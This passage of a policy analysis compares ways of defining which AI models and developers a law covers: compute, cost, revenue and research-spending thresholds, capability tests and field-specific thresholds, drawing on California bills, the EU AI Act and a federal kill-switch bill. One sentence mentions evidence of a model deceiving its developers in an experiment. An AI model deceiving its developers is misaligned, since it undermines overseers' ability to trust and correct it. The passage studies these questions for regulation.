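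If every developer has the same g, this rule is equivalent to lowering the threshold on a schedule, because multiplying everyone's compute by 2.7 each year has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 2.7. The only difference is that a regulator could measure g again each year instead of relying on a forecast.

Effective compute would be more useful if it measured each developer's own efficiency, because developers differ so much. Suppose the law covers models above 10^26 operations of effective compute. One company is 30 times as efficient as a reference method and trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. Its effective compute is 1.5 × 10^26, so the law covers the model. Another company is half as efficient as the reference and uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its effective compute is 6 × 10^25, so the law does not cover its model. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations of raw compute would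 cover the second model and miss the first, which would be wrong in both cases if danger follows effective compute.

A regulator could measure a company's efficiency by having it train small models with its own methods and with reference methods, then comparing how much compute each set of methods needs for the same result. But small tests can be misleading because some methods save much more compute at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. The company would also have a reason to do poorly, since a poor result might exempt it from the law.

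The result also depends on which skill the regulator tests. Mertens and colleagues found that models differ more in efficiency on hard mathematics than on general knowledge. A regulator worried about biological weapons would need a measure of efficiency in that area, which nobody has published.

Testing the finished model's capabilities directly would avoid some of these problems. But the regulator would have to wait until the training run had ended, and would lose the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a measure.

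#### A fraction of the largest training run

The third kind of formula ties the threshold to the frontier. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

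A rough calculation shows why the count stays steady. Suppose the largest run uses 15% of the year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it use 90% between them. The smaller models in this group then share 75%. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they are on average about 39% as large as the largest, so their number is about:

(90% − 15%) / (15% × 0.39) ≈ 13

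Adding the largest model brings the count to 14. The calculation doesn't use the total amount of compute, so the count stays the same however fast the total grows.

The number of models covered depends on how concentrated the industry is. The threshold would cover about three models if the largest run used 50% of the compute, and about 45 if it used 5%. Kumar and Manning's forecast is steady partly because they assumed that compute would continue to be divided roughly as it was from 2017 to 2023.

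A steady count would help a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But the threshold would rise with the frontier while the compute needed for any particular capability fell. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 operations and grows 4.6-fold a year, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability starts at 10^26 operations and falls by two-thirds a year. After one year, the largest run would use about 69 times the compute needed for that capability, up from 5 times.

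| Year | Largest run | Threshold (a tenth of it) | Compute needed for the capability | Threshold divided by compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 95 |

At the start, the law covers every model with the dangerous capability. Two years later, a developer can use up to 95 times the compute needed for that capability and stay below the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, the limit would be nine times.

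This result is acceptable if a model is dangerous only when it is close to the frontier, as under the EU's relative standard. Even then, the rule works only if the largest training runs produce the most capable models. If the largest run is about 10^27 operations, as Sacks says, the threshold would be 10^26, and the law would not cover the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute than that.

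Developers also keep their compute totals secret, so a company might not be able to tell whether the law covered it without knowing a rival's total. California's Department of Technology would have to count this against the rule, because it must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting the totals in confidence and publishing a single threshold every January.

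One company could still move the threshold for everyone. If it trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and the law would stop covering new models that its competitors trained with 8 × 10^26. Basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run instead, and counting only one run per company, would prevent this.

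## What does a second criterion fix, and what does it make worse?

Legislators often add a second condition to a compute threshold, such as the cost of the training run or the developer's revenue. Its effect depends on whether the law requires both conditions or accepts either one.

### "And" removes models, "or" adds them

Take six invented models, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million.

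| Model | Training compute | Developer's revenue | Dangerous? | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | $10 billion | Yes | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Yes | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| D | 1.2 × 10^26 | $200 million | No | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
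| E | 10^24 | $10 billion | No | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| F | 2 × 10^24 | None | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The compute threshold alone covers two of the four dangerous models and one harmless model, D. Requiring both conditions excludes D but also excludes C, which is dangerous. Requiring only one of the two conditions covers three dangerous models and both harmless ones.

A second criterion can't add a model that the compute threshold missed if the law requires a model to meet both, and it can't exempt a model that the threshold caught if meeting either is enough. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 combined a cost test with a compute test, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the compute test could remove models from the bill's coverage, "but not the reverse".

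According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most requirements in California's current law, SB 53, apply only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue threshold. The revenue test therefore exempts smaller companies from most of the law, but it does not extend those requirements to capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

### Training cost

Early supporters of compute thresholds also expected them to work as cost tests. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* observed that training one of the largest models cost at least tens of millions of dollars, so rules aimed at those models would automatically exempt smaller developers. That exemption disappears as chips get cheaper and smaller developers can afford to train models above a fixed threshold.

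The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The dollar threshold would have risen with inflation.

At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations on H100s, so the compute test would at first have been harder to meet than the cost test. If a dollar buys 49% more operations each year, the cost test becomes the harder one after about ten months, and the bill's effective compute threshold would have risen every year from then on.

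From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations to cover more efficient models, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would still not have been covered, because training it costs only about $28 million.

A newer federal bill uses dollar thresholds instead of a compute figure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at the prevailing cloud price, if the company also earns at least $500 million a year from the technology and offers it to others. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the bill in July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency,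 with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The next table compares a cost test like this one with a fixed compute threshold. It assumes that a dangerous capability initially takes 10^26 operations and that better methods cut this by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Operations that $100 million buys | Compute needed for the capability | Cost threshold divided by compute needed | Fixed 10^26 threshold divided by compute needed |
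|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 64 | 27 |

The cost test keeps a start-up with $10 million outside the law no matter how cheap chips become. But by the third year, a developer can use 64 times the compute needed for the capability without being covered, compared with 27 times under the fixed threshold.

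A cost test can also become stricter when compute prices rise. At the one-year contract price of October 2025, $100 million bought about 8.5 × 10^25 operations on H100s. At the transaction price a year later, it bought 5.3 × 10^25. A chip shortage would therefore have lowered the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold by more than a third, without making models more dangerous.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as cost. Training with 8-bit numbers takes about half the chip-hours of training with 16-bit numbers, so two runs with the same number of operations could fall on opposite sides of a cost threshold. The Kill Switch Act's phrase "developed utilizing" might include failed experiments, which would bring in models whose final runs cost much less than the threshold.

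### Company size

#### Revenue

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test alongside SB 53's compute test to avoid overburdening start-ups. The legislature later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

A smaller frontier developer releasing a model has to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world without publishing a risk assessment.

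Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of what it can build. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product has almost no revenue. SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company may release several models before the stronger duties apply. But the test counts all revenue, not only revenue from AI, so Saudi Aramco, which has trained a model above 10^25 operations, would meet it on oil sales alone.

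Before SB 53 became law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that ordinary measures of company size could miss important developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could also bring in huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Requiring a compute threshold as well, as SB 53 does, largely avoids the second problem but not the first.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports concerns that some companies will avoid the law by keeping training runs just below 10^26 operations or by organising their business to stay below the revenue threshold. SB 53 makes the second tactic harder by adding together the revenue of companies under common control.

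#### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would replace the compute threshold with a test applied to the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative, and that legislators could use spending on compute instead of R&D spending.

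Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover a well-funded laboratory before it had any revenue. It would also cover efficient models from large companies. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations are a stronger example. Under SB 53, a large developer's duties apply only to its models above the threshold, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule could cover everything the company does.

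They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might have a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge. Using the two together could be dangerous even if neither is dangerous alone. A company might also fail to stop a spy from stealing a training method that would let another country build powerful models. A rule for the whole company can address both problems.

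A company test would also avoid some difficult decisions about which models count. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model counts, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. Under a company test based on spending, the developer remains covered either way.

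Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Drug regulators can examine one product at a time because a drug changes little after approval, but a financial product can become dangerous when the bank's practices get worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

A threshold set in dollars is reasonable if the aim is to follow the frontier, but it doesn't work as an absolute standard of danger. If each year a dollar buys 49% more operations and better methods triple what each operation achieves, then after three years a dollar buys about 89 times as much effective compute. A company that spends $90 million on compute could then match what would cost about $8 billion today, while staying far below the $1 billion threshold.

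Their sample wording also applies only to AI meant for a wide range of tasks. A company could spend $1 billion on models that only design proteins, and the wording would not cover it.

### Capability tests

A law could instead cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack by itself. This criterion comes closest to the purpose of the law, because coverage would depend on whether a model is dangerous, regardless of its size or how much compute it used.

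Timing is a major problem for criteria based on test results. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so legislators can't use test results to decide who must secure a model from the first day of training. *The California Report* calls the moment when someone can first measure a quantity its "determination time".

If a positive test result brings new duties, a company also has a reason to test less thoroughly or not at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a perverse incentive, and consider it especially harmful because the public depends on these companies for much of what it knows about AI risks. They add that researchers still disagree about which results should cause concern. For example, evidence that a model deceived its developers in an experiment may or may not predict what it will do elsewhere.

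Heim and Koessler think capability test results are harder for outsiders to verify than training compute, but *The California Report* notes that outsiders can rerun a test, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Both views seem right for some models. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's help to test a model used only inside the company. In that case, a cloud provider's records of compute use may be easier to obtain.

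A capability test can also make a law narrower. A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI employees and training above 10^26 operations. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the act would cover a company only if it met specified scale thresholds and also controlled a system above a capability threshold set by a new commission. The capability test would exempt large companies whose models are harmless. Small companies that don't meet the scale thresholds would be exempt even if their models were dangerous.

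To cover those companies, a law needs an "or" rule and someone to test their models. A start-up with no duty to test may never discover that its model is dangerous. The law could require all developers above a low compute threshold to test their models, and impose stricter duties only when the results show danger. Those developers could then no longer avoid the law by not testing, though models below the low threshold would still not be covered.

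### Lower thresholds for particular fields

Executive Order 14110 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and mainly on biological sequence data. The alternative test extended the order to small models in a field where they might be dangerous, and its data requirement kept the lower threshold from applying to all other models.

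If a threshold of 10^23 operations applied to all models, it would cover hundreds of them, by Epoch AI's count. Few of those were biology models, so the order could set a threshold for biology models a thousand times lower than its general one without covering most of the industry.

This design still has weaknesses. Many university laboratories can now afford a run of 10^23 operations, so the order would have applied to them, although most of their protein models are probably harmless. A narrower definition could help, such as one limited to models trained on data from viruses that infect humans. Better methods also lower the compute needed in biology, so a fixed threshold of 10^23 may come to miss dangerous models, as one of 10^26 may.

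The approach is harder to extend to hacking. Most models that can find flaws in software are general language models, and they learn to do this partly from the same code that makes them useful to programmers. A low threshold for models trained mainly on code would cover many ordinary programming assistants but miss a general model that is better at hacking.

### Designating models one at a time

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission should consider. As *The California Report* summarises them, they include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, the results of capability tests, and how widely people use the model. One measure of a model's reach is whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can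 also send the Commission a formal alert about a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

Designation brings additional models under the rules without lowering the threshold for everyone, so it can correct a mistake without creating many new ones. It works best for models that are already well known. If a European company released an unusually efficient model that matched the frontier with 8 × 10^24 operations, its test scores and customers would quickly attract attention.

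A model trained with little compute that has one dangerous skill is much harder to find. It may have few customers, and an open-weight model may have no registered users because people can download it anonymously. Even if the Commission finds the model, it can designate the model only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A model that could help someone make a virus but was two years behind the frontier in everything else might not qualify. The rules don't cover a model that produces only protein sequences, because it isn't general-purpose.

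The Kill Switch Act would give officials broader power by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update by regulation, every year, which companies and systems the act covers. The department would consider the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's abilities in hacking or in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Officials could apparently lower the $100 million figure or use a different measure. The bill is therefore more adaptable than its starting definitions suggest, but a small developer might not know from one year to the next whether the act will apply.

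### A low compute threshold with a size condition

A rule that covers only models meeting both the compute threshold and a second criterion will miss more dangerous models than the compute threshold alone would, if legislators leave that threshold unchanged. They can lower the threshold when they add the second criterion, and use a condition on company size to protect start-ups.

In the example of six models, a law could cover only those that meet two conditions, more than 10^25 training operations and more than $500 million in revenue. It would cover two dangerous models, A and B, and neither of the harmless ones. The original threshold of 10^26 operations alone also covered two dangerous models, but it covered a harmless one as well.

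The compute threshold can be set even lower for large companies, because they can afford to evaluate more models. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls from 10^26 operations by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^24 would keep covering models with that capability for about four years, compared with two for 10^25. It would still exclude most of the small models these companies train for experiments and minor features.

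California's AB 1 resembles this combination, although its size condition is research spending instead of revenue. Its lighter duties depend on compute alone, so in the example they would also apply to models C and D. The state would then at least know about the dangerous model C, but it would still miss model F.

### The small developer that remains

Model F could come from a company with 20 employees, no revenue and $3 million to spend on its final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 2 × 10^24 operations. The company can use published methods and perhaps train on the outputs of a stronger model. Even if Model F can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, none of the cost, revenue or research-spending tests above would cover it. The lower threshold for biology would apply only if the company had trained the model mainly on biological sequences.

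SB 53's yearly review is unlikely to close this gap. Under the enacted text in AGORA, the Department of Technology must recommend definitions that apply to developers "at the frontier" and, for the stronger duties, to "well-resourced" ones, and the company is neither. The legislature acknowledged in the same act that smaller companies might eventually require another law.

The bills introduced in December 2026 don't provide a second criterion. Mowshowitz supports both AB 1 and SB 27, a stricter California bill that would limit how much compute companies can use for AI research, but says the meaningful restrictions in both bills apply only to frontier laboratories.

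*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says the choice of which companies to cover will shape how California manages AI risks for years. According to its summary, the state will need to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Better evaluation and reporting could help with small developers, but the summary has no separate proposal for them.

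The Governor of California goes further by recommending baseline standards for all AI companies. How useful this is depends on what the standards require. A $1 million evaluation would cost the company in the example a third of its training budget, while a duty to report serious incidents would cost it almost nothing unless something went wrong. Two recently signed laws may lower the price of evaluation over time. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent AI safety verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

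The governor's recommendations would also let the state order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. Such an order could stop a small company from running the model on its own servers, but it could not stop people who have already downloaded a copy.

*The California Report* makes a stronger case for incident reporting than for any rule based on company size. Developers would have to report harmful events, and users could do so voluntarily. Officials could learn about dangers they had not anticipated, then pass the reports to agencies with existing authority over public health or computer crime. SB 53 also lets the public file reports, but its definition of a critical safety incident covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Removing that limit would be a simple way to include small developers.

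Cloud companies could provide an earlier warning. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 placed duties on both compute providers and developers, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. Under SB 1047, operators of large clusters would have had to check the identity of customers above a certain size. A run of 2 × 10^24 operations might have been too small to require a check, and lowering the limit to include it would mean checking many ordinary customers.

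A reporting rule could work fairly well for hacking, because an early incident may be minor and companies can then repair their software. But if a model helps someone release a virus, the first report may come after people are already ill. That is a good reason to keep a low compute threshold for biology, even if it sometimes burdens harmless research.
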